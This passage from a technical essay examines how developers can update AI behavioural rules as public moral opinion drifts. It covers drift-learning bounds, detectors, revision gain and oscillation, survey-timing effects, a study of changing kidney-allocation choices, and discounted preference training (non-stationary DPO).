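Here "≲" means "at most, up to a constant factor". The sum is smallest when *w* is about (*d*/Δ²)^(1/3). Both terms are then on the order of (*d*Δ)^(1/3), so the best achievable error grows as the cube root of the product of *d* and the drift rate Δ. In 1998 Philip Long showed that a learner can achieve error of this order and that no method can guarantee a lower order, as Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) recount in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*.

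The worked example follows the same law. Opinion drifts 2 percentage points per 100 verdicts, or 0.0002 per verdict, and the best window holds 232 verdicts. Collecting verdicts faster helps because opinion moves less between them. The bound also implies that a rule with five adjustable weights needs about five times as many verdicts a year as a rule with one cutoff to reach the same error, so each extra distinction makes a rule harder to keep current.

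### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

All of these methods need an upper limit on Δ before they start. Mazzetto and Upfal call that unrealistic and give a method that doesn't need one. It starts with a window of *r* = 1 verdict and compares the average over the latest *r* verdicts with the average over the latest 2*r*. If the two are close, the method doubles the window and compares again. If they differ by more than noise would explain, it stops and keeps the window at *r*.

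This works because the method never has to measure the drift. When the longer and shorter windows give similar results, the older verdicts reduce noise and do little harm. When the results differ, opinion must have moved substantially within the longer window, so any window at least that long could have a large error. With high probability, the method's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, and the method also adapts when there is no drift.

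The constant factor is large. For a single yes-or-no question and a 5% chance of failure, standard estimates of noise put the proof's stopping threshold above 50 points until the window holds roughly 1,000 verdicts. The method compares the window's average with the average over a window twice as long. The longer window contains the shorter one, so the two averages can't differ by more than 50 points, and the method couldn't stop earlier even if opinion had completely reversed. To stop earlier, a developer would have to lower the threshold and give up the guarantee. With a threshold of two standard errors and 100 verdicts a year, the method would most often stop at 512 verdicts in the worked example, or about five years. Its error would be 5.6 points, compared with the best possible 4, and it would need about ten years of data to make the comparison.

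*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) presents an algorithm that adapts to unknown drift when the target is a set of proportions, such as the share of a panel that chooses each number from 1 to 7. The algorithm estimates the noise from the data, so its guarantee can be tighter when the distribution is simple. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) cover arbitrary weights on past data, including windows and discounting. They separate learning error from drift error and find the same trade-off for smooth drift and abrupt breaks.

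*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) may contain the most relevant new result for moral verdicts. It assumes that each case has some chance of getting the wrong label, but that this chance always stays below a limit η, which is less than one half. If "wrong" means contrary to the majority, a case that splits the panel 60 to 40 gets a wrong label 40% of the time. Ma and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable can shrink at the faster, square-root rate, as √(*d*Δ/(1 − 2η)) up to logarithmic factors. With η at 40%, this is 2.2 times the noise-free error. The advantage disappears as the majority narrows, and it applies only to predicting which side the majority takes. A developer who needs to know the size of the majority is still limited to the slower, cube-root rate.

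The method behind the faster rate can also take exponentially long to run. For rules based on weighted sums, which are the halfspaces of the title, Ma and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the cube root in the drift rate, though this evidence rests on an unproven conjecture about what such algorithms can do. A slow search may be practical for five features and a few hundred verdicts, but probably not for a long rulebook.

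### What the bounds assume

Every error bound requires some limit on how the target changes. Helmbold and Long describe the extreme case, where the correct answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no", and no method can be right more than half the time. *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (2018) likewise states that learning from drifting data is almost impossible without an assumption about how the data changes. The usual assumption is a limit on how fast the target changes, and the bounds then hold for every sequence of changes within that limit.

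A developer can sometimes estimate today's support more accurately by assuming a steady trend. If support rose by exactly 2 points a year, a straight line fitted to ten years of verdicts would have a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 4 for the best window. But moral trends do reverse. If support had started to fall by 2 points a year two years ago, the fitted line would be off by about 6 points. The window's estimate lags behind changes in support, but its error would still be 4 points because it doesn't assume that the trend continues.

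Most of the bounds also assume that verdicts are independent. If a news story shifts everyone's answers by 3 points on the day of the survey, an estimate from 10,000 of that day's verdicts will still be off by about 3 points, well above the 0.9 in the table. Brock and Nagler allow verdicts to depend on one another if the dependence fades with time, but dependent verdicts generally carry less information than independent ones.

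The rules must also be simple enough to learn, meaning that *d* is finite. Nobody knows *d* for rules in ordinary English that a language model interprets. Counting the distinctions in a rule gives a rough idea at best, because a single word such as "harm" can involve many of them. The cube root is therefore more useful for showing how error changes with additional verdicts or complexity than for predicting how large the error will be.

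Helmbold and Long's target also follows a path fixed before the learner sees any examples, so the learner cannot affect it. If people's verdicts start to follow the rule, that assumption fails and the bounds no longer apply.

### Detectors and stored rules

Many people's views stay settled for years, and a short window would throw away verdicts that are still good. A drift detector keeps everything until the data show a change. The best-known detector, ADWIN, comes from *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007). It keeps a window of verdicts in order of time. When a new verdict arrives, ADWIN tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part and compares the two averages for each cut. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is higher when either part is small, ADWIN drops the older part. Otherwise the window grows.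 Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms or misses real changes.

Change detection works well when moral judgments stay stable for long periods and occasionally shift suddenly, as they might after a new capability or a major event. It works less well for slow drift, because each year's change may be too small to set off the detector even as the rules fall further behind.

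For recurring drift, developers can also keep a store of old models. *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025) describes an early system of this type. When its detector signals a change, the system tests every stored model on the new data. It reuses a model that is accurate enough or, if there is none, trains a new one and adds it to the store. *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* instead combines the old models and gives more weight to those that fit best.

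The equivalent for a rulebook would be to keep earlier wordings. Suppose two wordings fit different public moods, and support for silence differs by 10 percentage points between those moods on each of 20 cases. About 250 verdicts, spread across the 20 cases, would identify the better wording 95% of the time. Estimating each case from scratch to within 5 percentage points would take about 350 verdicts per case, or 7,000 in total. Whether a store of earlier versions is worthwhile depends on how quickly a new model could learn from fresh data. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) suggests checking this in advance with learning curves, which show how performance improves as examples accumulate.

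Few moral changes seem regular enough for this. For seasonal cycles, it is simpler to survey in the same month each year. If acceptance of some behavior returns to where it was ten years ago, people may have new reasons for the same judgment, so the rule's old wording could fail on similar cases.

### How long detection takes

A detector needs a fairly strict threshold because it makes many comparisons. With a threshold of two standard errors, yearly checks on 20 cases would produce about one false alarm a year, as with Gallup's 20 questions. At three standard errors, they would produce about one every 18 years. The table shows how many new verdicts a sudden shift typically takes to reach three standard errors. It assumes support near 50% and a record long enough for the developer to know the old average exactly, so real detection would be slower.

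| Size of shift | New verdicts needed | At 100 a year | At 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 56 | 7 months | 2 days |
| 10 points | 225 | 2.3 years | 8 days |
| 5 points | 900 | 9 years | 5 weeks |

With 100 verdicts a year, a detector takes about 2.3 years to find a 10-point shift. By then, a simple window covering the last 2.3 years would contain only verdicts made after the shift. The detector therefore reacts no faster than the simple window, though it allows a longer window, and so less noise, while opinion is stable. Slow drift takes even longer to detect. If support drifts by 2 points a year, the developer would need almost ten years of verdicts to detect the change by comparing the newer half of the record with the older half, and support would have moved by about 19 points in that time. With 10,000 verdicts a year, the same comparison would take about two years.

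Unstable answers slow detection further, so the cases that most need monitoring also take the most verdicts to monitor. If people answer against their own view 14% of the time, roughly the rate in the controversial kidney cases, a 10-point shift in views shows up as only 7.2 points in the survey. Detecting it then takes about 430 verdicts instead of 225.

Collecting verdicts on a single case can be affordable. At the dilemma experiment's rate of six ratings for a dollar, 10,000 verdicts cost under $1,700. But a rulebook might depend on 500 hard cases, and covering each one as thoroughly would take five million verdicts a year and cost more than $800,000. Verdicts from doctors or lawyers would cost far more, and there may not be enough of these experts to ask.

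Developers can manage with fewer verdicts by pooling similar cases. With 100 verdicts a year on each of 20 cases, they could detect a 10-point shift across all the cases in about six weeks. But the same shift on the eulogy case alone would move the pooled average by only half a point.

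## When a revision loop lags, overcorrects or oscillates

Learning theory helps a developer decide how many old verdicts to use when estimating what people want now. The developer must also decide how much to change the rule after each survey.

Suppose a rule governs when an assistant may keep quiet about a painful fact. The rule's position is the percentage of a fixed set of cases in which its wording allows silence, and the target is the percentage of the time that people would choose silence in those cases. Each quarter, the developer asks 100 new people to judge one randomly chosen case each. If opinion is near 50%, the result is typically off by 5 points by chance. The target rises by half a point a quarter, or 2 points a year.

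Each revision closes a fraction *K* of the gap between the rule and the latest survey, where *K* is the gain:

new rule = old rule + *K* × (survey result − old rule)

### The best gain for steady drift

Call the gap just before a revision *G*. The revision leaves (1 − *K*)*G* of it, and the target then moves by the drift *d* before the next survey. The gap stops growing when these two add up to *G* again:

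*G* = (1 − *K*)*G* + *d*, so lag = *d*/*K*

The noise takes one more step. The new rule is (1 − *K*) times the old rule plus *K* times the survey result. If each survey has noise with variance σ², independent of earlier surveys, the variance *V* that ends up in the rule must satisfy:

*V* = (1 − *K*)²*V* + *K*²σ², so *V* = σ² × *K*/(2 − *K*)

Deriving the variance by adding up the weights on all past observations, as in Montana State University's notes on control charts, gives the same result in the long run. The table applies both formulas to the example. The last column shows how often the rule moves down while opinion is moving up.

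| Gain | Lag | Noise in the rule | Total error | Revisions against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 points | 1.1 points | 5.1 points | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 47% |

Total error is lowest at a gain of about 0.31. Nearly all of the error is lag at a gain of 0.1 and noise at a gain of 1. Even at 0.3, almost two revisions in five go against the trend. Many of these are useful because they undo earlier noise, but users would see a rule that keeps changing direction. A developer who cares about predictability might therefore accept a lower gain, such as 0.2, where the total error is 3.0 points, only slightly above the minimum.

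Small departures from the best setting add little error, which Nau (2014) calls the "flat minimum" principle in *Forecasting with moving averages*. In his worked example, gains of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gave similar forecast errors (99.6, 98.4 and 101.1), while copying the latest value gave 121.8. With ten times as many people in each survey, the best gain in the silence example would rise to about 0.59 and the error would fall to 1.3 points.

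The two formulas are theorems about numbers, and they hold exactly when the drift is constant and the noise is independent and equally large across surveys. They apply to a written rule only by analogy, because nobody can pick words that close exactly 30% of a gap, and a new phrase may move some cases a lot and others not at all. The developer can only measure the gain afterward, by having a model apply the old and new wordings to the same cases.

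### Correcting for chance

The statistician W. Edwards Deming devised an experiment to show the harm in adjusting a process without first studying why it varies. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get it to stop as close as possible to a target. The marble rolls a little, so it usually misses. Deming called moving the funnel in response to such misses "tampering".

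If the funnel starts directly above the target and nobody moves it, each marble misses by its own random roll, with variance σ². Now suppose that after every miss, someone moves the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction. If the first marble stops 3 centimeters to the right, they move the funnel 3 centimeters to the left. The second marble's miss is then its own roll minus the first marble's roll. The two rolls are independent, so the variance doubles to 2σ² and the typical miss is 41% larger.

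When a revision loop has a gain (*K*) of 1, each revision closes the whole gap between the rule and the latest survey. If people's judgments aren't changing and the rule already matches them, any gap is due to chance, and closing it moves the rule away from what people want. The variance of the gap between the rule and the next survey is then twice what it would have been if the developer had left the rule alone. For other gains below 2, the factor is 2/(2 − *K*), so a gain of 0.3 adds only 18%. When the gain is above 1, each revision overshoots and the rule swings from side to side. These swings die away if the gain is below 2 and grow if it is above 2.

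People find it hard to leave a process alone. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes an experiment in which volunteers fired a catapult at a target 80 inches away. Their shots varied most when they could adjust the catapult as they saw fit.

But the funnel is a special case, because its target is fixed and each miss is independent of the others. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that such situations are uncommon in industries that run continuous processes, where active adjustment has given excellent results for decades. In those industries, a deviation often persists until someone corrects it. Moral opinion has both independent and persistent deviations. Leaving the rule alone would be right for a population with settled views, but with the drift in the example, the rule would be 20 points out of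 date after ten years.

Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* also lists two worse strategies that Deming described. The first is to measure each correction from the original target, ignoring where the funnel now stands. The second is to set the funnel over the spot where the last marble came to rest. Reshef says in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the first makes the system "explode", while the second takes it further and further from the target.

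Both mistakes have plausible counterparts in rule-writing. A developer makes the first by collecting complaints about the current version but applying the corrections to the original draft. If the original was right and the current version is 6 points too lax, the next version will be 6 points too strict. The correction after that swings it back, and each round adds new noise.

The second mistake can happen without anyone choosing it, if people come to judge an assistant by what assistants already do. If each survey returned the rule's current position plus noise, then with a gain of 0.3 and noise of 5 points, each revision would move the rule about 1.5 points in a random direction. After 40 quarters, the rule would typically be 9.5 points from where it began, although every survey had seemed to support the rule. This is an extreme case, since real verdicts surely depend on more than the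 current rule.

### When smoothing is the best possible method

Closing a fixed fraction of each gap is the same as discounting older surveys, a method forecasters call exponential smoothing. The economist Milton Friedman assumed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income this way. According to QuantEcon's lectures on economic modeling, he justified the assumption only informally. Another economist, John Muth, then asked under what conditions this would be the right way to forecast.

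Muth's answer, in 1960, was a random walk plus white noise. The target moves by an independent random step each round, and each observation adds independent noise of constant size. McCulloch (2005), in *The Kalman Foundations of Adaptive Least Squares, With Application to U.S. Inflation*, explains that exponential smoothing is optimal in the long run only for this kind of process, and only with the right gain. Let ρ be the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise. Then:

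best *K* = 1 / (1/2 + √(1/4 + 1/ρ))

In QuantEcon's worked example, steps have a typical size of 1 and noise has a typical size of 5, so ρ is 1/25 and the best gain is 0.18. In the silence example, random steps of half a point a quarter would give a ρ of 1/100 and a best gain of 0.095. That is less than a third of the best gain for a steady drift of the same size, because random steps partly cancel out. After 16 quarters, random steps typically leave opinion 2 points from where it started, compared with 8 points for steady drift.

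So the developer needs to know whether opinion moves in random steps or drifts steadily, as well as how fast it moves. A gain of 0.095 gives an error of 1.6 points if the steps are random, but 5.4 points if the drift is steady. A gain of 0.3 gives 2.2 points with random steps and 2.7 with steady drift. Without good evidence for random steps, the higher gain is safer. American opinion on same-sex relations and marijuana moved in one direction for many years before reversing, which looks more like steady drift over the lifetime of a rulebook.

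The best gain also starts high and falls as surveys accumulate, a result McCulloch credits to Rudolf Kalman. Muth derived only its long-run value. If a developer knows nothing about a new question, the first survey should set the rule. With ρ at 1/100, the second should close about half of the gap between the rule and the new survey result, the third about a third, and so on, until the gain settles at about 0.095. A new rule about assistants that speak in a dead brother's voice should therefore change much more in response to each survey in its first year than an old rule about white lies.

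In principle, a developer can estimate the gain from past surveys. McCulloch did this for monthly US inflation and found a long-run gain of 0.0078, which makes the inflation estimate about as precise as an average over 10.7 years. But he had data from 1913 to 2005, while a developer with eight quarterly surveys would have to guess the gain.

### Complaints about an earlier version

So far, every verdict has described what people want and has arrived before the next revision. If verdicts instead arrive *m* rounds late, but people still state the acceptable level itself (for example, by judging cases without knowing the current rule), the rule's lag grows from *d*/*K* to *d*/*K* + *md*. In the example, a delay of three quarters adds 1.5 points. The rule can't start to oscillate on its own at any gain below 1, because the delayed survey doesn't depend on what the rule was.

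Complaints are different. A complaint that the assistant is too strict or too lax is about the assistant that the person has been using. If the developer reads the complaints one round late, they describe a version that the last revision has already replaced. The developer then corrects the same fault twice:

next gap = current gap − *K* × previous gap

The table follows a rule that starts 8 points too strict, with no drift or noise. Negative numbers mean the rule is too lax.

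| Gain | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 8 | −1.6 | −11.2 | −9.3 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 10.3 | −8.1 |

At a gain of 0.5, the rule reaches its target in the second round and then overshoots, because the complaints are still about a rule that was 4 points too strict. It then swings around the target by smaller and smaller amounts, which engineers call ringing. At a gain of 1 the swings never die away, and at 1.2 they grow.

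Two theorems give the exact limits for a delay of *m* rounds. Chatzarakis and Stavroulakis (2006), in *Oscillations of First Order Linear Delay Difference Equations*, recount Lynn Erbe and B. G. Zhang's 1989 result that every path of the gap oscillates if the gain is above *m*^*m*/(*m* + 1)^(*m* + 1), which is 1/4 for a delay of one round. Below that limit, at least one path does not oscillate. Simon Levin and Robert May showed in 1976 that the swings die out and the gap shrinks to zero exactly when the gain is between 0 and 2 sin(π/(4*m* + 2)). This is the version in *Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006), rewritten here in terms of *m*.

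| Age of the complaints | Rings above a gain of | Never settles at or above |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 2 |
| 1 round | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 rounds | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 rounds | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Ringing also amplifies survey noise because each chance error starts a new swing. With a one-round delay, drift of half a point per quarter and a gain of 0.5, the total error is 4.0 points instead of 3.1.

These theorems assume that the strength of the complaints is proportional to the gap. If strength is measured as the share of people who say "too strict" minus the share who say "too lax", this may be roughly true when the gap is small. It can't be true when the gap is large, because at most 100% of people can complain, so real swings would stop growing at some size. But a developer who hears only which side is complaining more, and always moves the rule by the same amount, will keep stepping back and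 forth across the target even without a delay.

The remedy is to record which version each complaint is about. If people found version 3 to be 4 points too strict, and version 3 allowed silence in 46% of cases, they want silence allowed in about 50%, whatever version is now in force. The complaint then shows what level people want, so the delay causes only lag, not overcorrection or oscillation. Asking people to judge cases directly also avoids the problem, provided they judge the case and not the assistant they are used to.

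### Clauses that must permit or forbid

A developer can't adjust every rule in small steps. A clause on the eulogy case either lets the assistant keep quiet or doesn't, so a small change in opinion can reverse it.

Suppose the developer surveys a new sample of 100 people four times a year and permits silence whenever more than half favor it. If true support stays at exactly 50%, each survey is equally likely to come out on either side, so the clause will flip after about half of the surveys, or twice a year. At 55% support it will still flip about once a year, even though a clear majority always favors silence.

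The usual fix is to set separate thresholds, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The developer might permit silence only when support reaches 60%, and forbid it again when support falls to 40%. With true support at 50%, a survey reaches the relevant threshold about one time in 35, so the clause flips about once in nine years. Smoothing the survey results first allows the thresholds to be closer together. With a gain of 0.3 and thresholds of 55% and 45%, the clause would flip less than once in 14 years.

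This stability delays changes that a majority already wants. If support rises by 2 points a year, a threshold of 55% delays the change by two and a half years after support passes 50%, and a threshold of 60% delays it by five. Between the two thresholds, the clause also depends on which rule the company started with. Two companies whose surveys both show 52% support could have opposite rules because one started by permitting silence and the other by forbidding it. That seems acceptable where opinion is evenly split, since either rule would disappoint about as many people. It is harder to defend if wrongly permitting silence would do much more damage than wrongly forbidding it, or the reverse. The developer could then set the thresholds at unequal distances from 50%.

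### Survey dates and seasonal cycles

Americans seem to endorse loyalty, authority and purity most strongly in spring and autumn. Suppose support for a clause follows the same pattern, rising to 3 points above its average every April and October and falling to 3 points below it every January and July.

A developer who surveys every April will never see the cycle, because the results stay level, and the rule will sit 3 points above the yearly average. Surveying every April and October produces the same result. Surveys in January, April, July and October do show the cycle, alternating between low and high. But if the gain is 1, the April survey sets the rule to the high April level for July, when opinion is low, and the gap between rule and opinion is always 6 points. Leaving the rule at the yearly average would keep the gap to 3 points. Even a gain of 0.3 makes the gap slightly larger than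 that, at 3.5 points.

Surveys taken at different points in the cycle can make it look like drift. If a survey runs every 11 months, each one falls one month earlier in the six-month cycle than the last. The results rise for nearly three years and then fall for nearly three, at an average of about 2 points a year, as fast as the real drift in the silence example.

Delayed complaints can cause a much larger error. With a one-round delay and a gain near 1, the loop swings with a period of about six rounds, as the table of gaps shows. If the developer revises the rule monthly, the seasonal cycle also lasts six rounds, so it reinforces the loop's swings. The same 3-point cycle then produces a gap of up to 6 points at a gain of 0.5 and 15 points at a gain of 0.8. These figures are exact for the equation and a regular wave, but no one has reported such a resonance in an AI rulebook.

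A simple precaution is to set the rule to the average of the last four quarterly surveys. Any pattern that repeats every year then cancels out, except for chance variation. By Nau's formula, the average age of the data in such a forecast is (4 + 1)/2, or 2.5 rounds, so the lag in the silence example is 1.25 points. The noise is 2.5 points and the total error is 2.8 points, slightly more than with the best gain.

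### Extrapolating the trend

A developer could also try to remove the lag by predicting where opinion will be next quarter. The standard method comes from Charles Holt, who developed it in the 1950s for the US Navy's research office. It keeps a running estimate of the trend alongside the level. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, writes it in terms of the latest error, which is the survey result minus the forecast:

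new level = forecast + α × error

new trend = old trend + αγ × error

next forecast = new level + new trend

The developer uses each forecast as the next rule and changes the estimated trend only when a forecast is wrong. If opinion drifts at a constant rate, the trend estimate can therefore settle only once the average error is zero, and the lag disappears. This is a theorem, and it holds for any constant rate of drift.

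The same feature causes the overshoot. When opinion reverses, the estimated trend stays wrong for a while before it adjusts. For the trend to go from +0.5 to −0.5 points a quarter with α at 0.3 and γ at 0.1, the errors must add up to 1/(0.3 × 0.1), or about 33 points, spread over many quarters. In the example, the rule keeps rising for two quarters after opinion turns, and its overshoot peaks at 2.4 points after five or six quarters.

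| | Simple smoothing, gain 0.3 | Extrapolation, α = 0.3, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag while the trend continues | 1.7 points | 0 |
| Noise in the rule | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Total error while the trend continues | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Largest total error after a reversal | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Extrapolation reduces error by only 0.2 points while the trend lasts, because estimating the trend adds noise. After a reversal, it is the less accurate method for nearly four years. American acceptance of same-sex relations reversed after about two decades of growth, so a developer who extrapolated it in 2022 would have overestimated it just as it started to fall. Larger surveys or faster drift would make extrapolation more attractive, but it would still risk overshooting at a reversal. In Nau's own example, adding a trend to a series that wandered up and down gave errors of 98.9 and 100.9, no better than the 98.4 from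 simple smoothing.

A compromise is to shrink the estimated trend by a constant factor each round, so that the forecast gradually levels off. A factor of 0.8 would cut the lag in the example from 1.7 points to 1.2. Gardner concludes in a review of the forecasting literature that this "damped trend" is still difficult to beat as a default. The forecasts in that review were mostly of business and economic data, and whether damping works as well for moral opinion is an open question.

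Any method a developer chooses is worth testing first on invented surveys with a known drift. Gardner, in *Further Notes on Lagging Forecasts*, recalls finding 23 errors in published versions of these trend formulas, repeated over 20 years of articles and textbooks. All of them made the forecasts lag behind the data, which is the problem the formulas are meant to correct.

### Clauses that affect one another

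A real rulebook has many clauses, and a model interprets them together. If a developer loosens a clause about telling users painful facts, the model may also point out a user's mistakes less often.

Kipnis and Komissarova give conditions under which several quantities that affect one another through a delay will settle. Suppose two clauses are both too strict, and each correction to one also moves the other by 80% as much. The developer acts on complaints that are one round old, with a gain of 0.6 for each clause. Either clause would settle if the developer revised it alone, since 0.6 is below the limit of 1. If the developer revises both, each clause gets its own correction plus 80% of the other's. The effective gain is then 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, so the swings grow because the gain is above the limit.

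The theorem doesn't establish how strongly real clauses affect each other. A developer can measure this by changing one clause and checking how the model's answers change on cases covered by other clauses. If those answers change a lot, revising the clauses one at a time would help, as long as the developer waits for verdicts on each change before making the next.

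## Experiments that train AI models on changing moral preferences

In the worked examples of lag and overshoot, the developer always knows how fast opinion is moving. Researchers who train AI models on changing preferences have either used real people's answers, where nobody knows the true rate of change, or simulated the change themselves.

### Kidney choices over five sessions

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues. Participants again chose which of two invented patients should get a kidney, but this time they saw eight features of each patient, including drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six of the choices appeared in every session, as before. Of the 1,227 people who passed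 the attention checks, the results cover the 404 who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

When people saw the same case repeatedly, they gave an answer other than their most frequent one 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent on the two cases where seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

As in the earlier experiment, answers varied more on close calls. They also varied more among people who weighed more features. Keswani and colleagues take these links as evidence that the variation is more than random noise. But noise would also produce the link with close calls. If someone rates two patients nearly equal, a small fluctuation is enough to change her answer, even if her view of what matters stays the same.

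To look for changes in the views themselves, the researchers again compared statistical models of the same person's answers from different sessions, and corrected for chance agreement. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This is better evidence of lasting change, because steady noise wouldn't make agreement fall as the gap grows. But the correlation is weak (−0.12), so the time between sessions accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in how the pairs of models rank on agreement.

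### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on two measures: how stable their answers to the repeated cases were, and how well the models of their successive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models of successive sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
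| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing the weights |

The two measures have a correlation of 0.65, so most people were stable on both or unstable on both. We would expect this correlation even if nobody's views changed, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers is unreliable. The 153 people in the last row may therefore be mainly those who gave the noisiest answers.

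The evidence that these 153 people kept changing their weights has a similar weakness. The researchers measured the change by adding up the squared differences in weights between successive sessions. A running total of squares can't fall, so its correlation of 0.74 with the session number doesn't show that anyone's priorities moved in a lasting direction. These people also answered faster than the 55 in the row above, which is consistent with careless answering.

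### How well AI models predicted the answers

The researchers trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. Two were small neural networks, which they trained separately for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested on the rest. One gave each patient a priority score and picked the patient with the higher score, while the other predicted the choice directly. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on half of everyone's answers combined.

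The scoring network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. GPT-2's gap was only five points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the personal networks did. A rulebook is more like GPT-2 than like the personal networks, since one rule has to serve everybody.

Much of the 16-point gap could be error that no model can avoid. If the most stable people answered against their own view 5% of the time and the least stable did so 20% of the time, a perfect model of each person's view would still have error rates 15 points apart for the two groups.

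How much error grows after training matters more for a rule that has to last. Keswani and colleagues trained the scoring network on one session and tested it on all the later ones. For the least stable group, error clearly rose over time for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the result for the second session just missed statistical significance. The table shows how much error rose between the tenth choice after training and the end of the fifth session, as estimated from their regression.

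| Session used for training | Most stable group | Least stable group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Second | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 4.1 |

The models seem to become less accurate over time, with error rising by up to about four points in little more than a week, but the pattern is irregular. When the models were trained on the second session, error rose more for the most stable people than for the least stable. The pattern was different again for the other personal network, where error rose by up to about seven points for the least stable group and five and a half for the most stable.

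The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-2 because single sessions provided too little data to fine-tune it. It is therefore unknown whether a model of the whole group would also lose accuracy over time. If some people come to care more about life years gained and others less, the changes could cancel out in the group.

Even a clear rise in error could come from people answering more carelessly in later sessions. Training a network on the fifth session and testing it on earlier ones would help to check this. The network should do worse on the first session than on the fourth if people's views drift, but better on the first if people only become more careless.

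### Why the choices couldn't reveal the cause

Suppose one participant thinks about the patients for a week and concludes that life years gained should decide nearly every case. Another gets bored and looks only at life years because that is quick. Both could make the same choices in every session. A developer would want to follow the first person's new view and disregard the second person's shortcut, but a model trained on choices alone could not tell them apart.

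This problem affects the two groups in the table that simplified their decisions. Keswani and colleagues point out that the cause could be mental fatigue, but that people are also known to form their preferences while making choices, often starting with a complicated approach and simplifying it. The behavior of the groups that kept weighing many features is also ambiguous, because they may not have settled on a view yet or may think a decision about a kidney should involve many considerations.

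Timing could help distinguish tiredness from a change of view. Tiredness should build up during a session and be gone two days later, while a change of view should carry over to the next session. But boredom with the whole study would also carry over.

The researchers asked people who finished all five sessions which features had influenced them. The two groups that had simplified their choices rated more features as important than their choices reflected. This slightly favors the view that they were taking a shortcut, since they still seemed to think the other features mattered. But the difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words.

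Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons along with their choices. In the eulogy case, a developer could ask anyone whose verdict has changed why it changed. Answers such as "I hadn't thought about his brother's widow" and "I don't remember what I said last time" would both be informative.

### Training that discounts old preferences

If a developer already knows that preferences have changed for good, the remaining problem is technical. Companies often train chatbots by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train a language model on such comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score *r*, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

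probability that people prefer A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Older methods train a separate model to supply the scores. DPO instead calculates them from the language model it is training:

*r*(A) = τ × log(probability of A now / probability of A before training)

A constant that is the same for both answers cancels out. The setting τ controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose τ is 1, and training has tripled the probability that the model keeps quiet in the eulogy case and halved the probability that it tells the man. The ratio has grown sixfold, so the model now implies that people prefer silence six times out of seven, or 86% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum over all comparisons of:

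−log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

This sum gives a choice from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) propose non-stationary DPO, a version for changing preferences. They let each answer's score depend on time, *r*(A, *t*), and aim for the scores that hold now. They multiply each comparison's term in the sum by γ^age, where γ is slightly below 1 and age is the number of time steps between that comparison and the newest data. The method applies the discounting that learning theorists use for drift to the training of a language model.

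Suppose a developer has 100 monthly rounds of comparisons, and people preferred telling the grieving man in the first 80 and silence in the last 20. Ordinary DPO would train the model on data in which 80% of the rounds favor telling him. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 rounds carry about 65% of the total weight, so the model would learn to keep quiet.

### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible model for current preferences. With *d* adjustable weights, *n* comparisons and a total amount of drift *B* over the whole record, the expected shortfall in score is, up to logarithmic factors, at most on the order of:

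*d* × *B*^(1/2) × *n*^(−1/4)

If the total drift stays the same, halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. The proof allows preferences to change suddenly or gradually, but the developer has to know an upper bound on *B* in advance to set γ. The proof also assumes that the data cover every time step and that the model's scores are weighted sums of fixed features, a much simpler model than a full language model.

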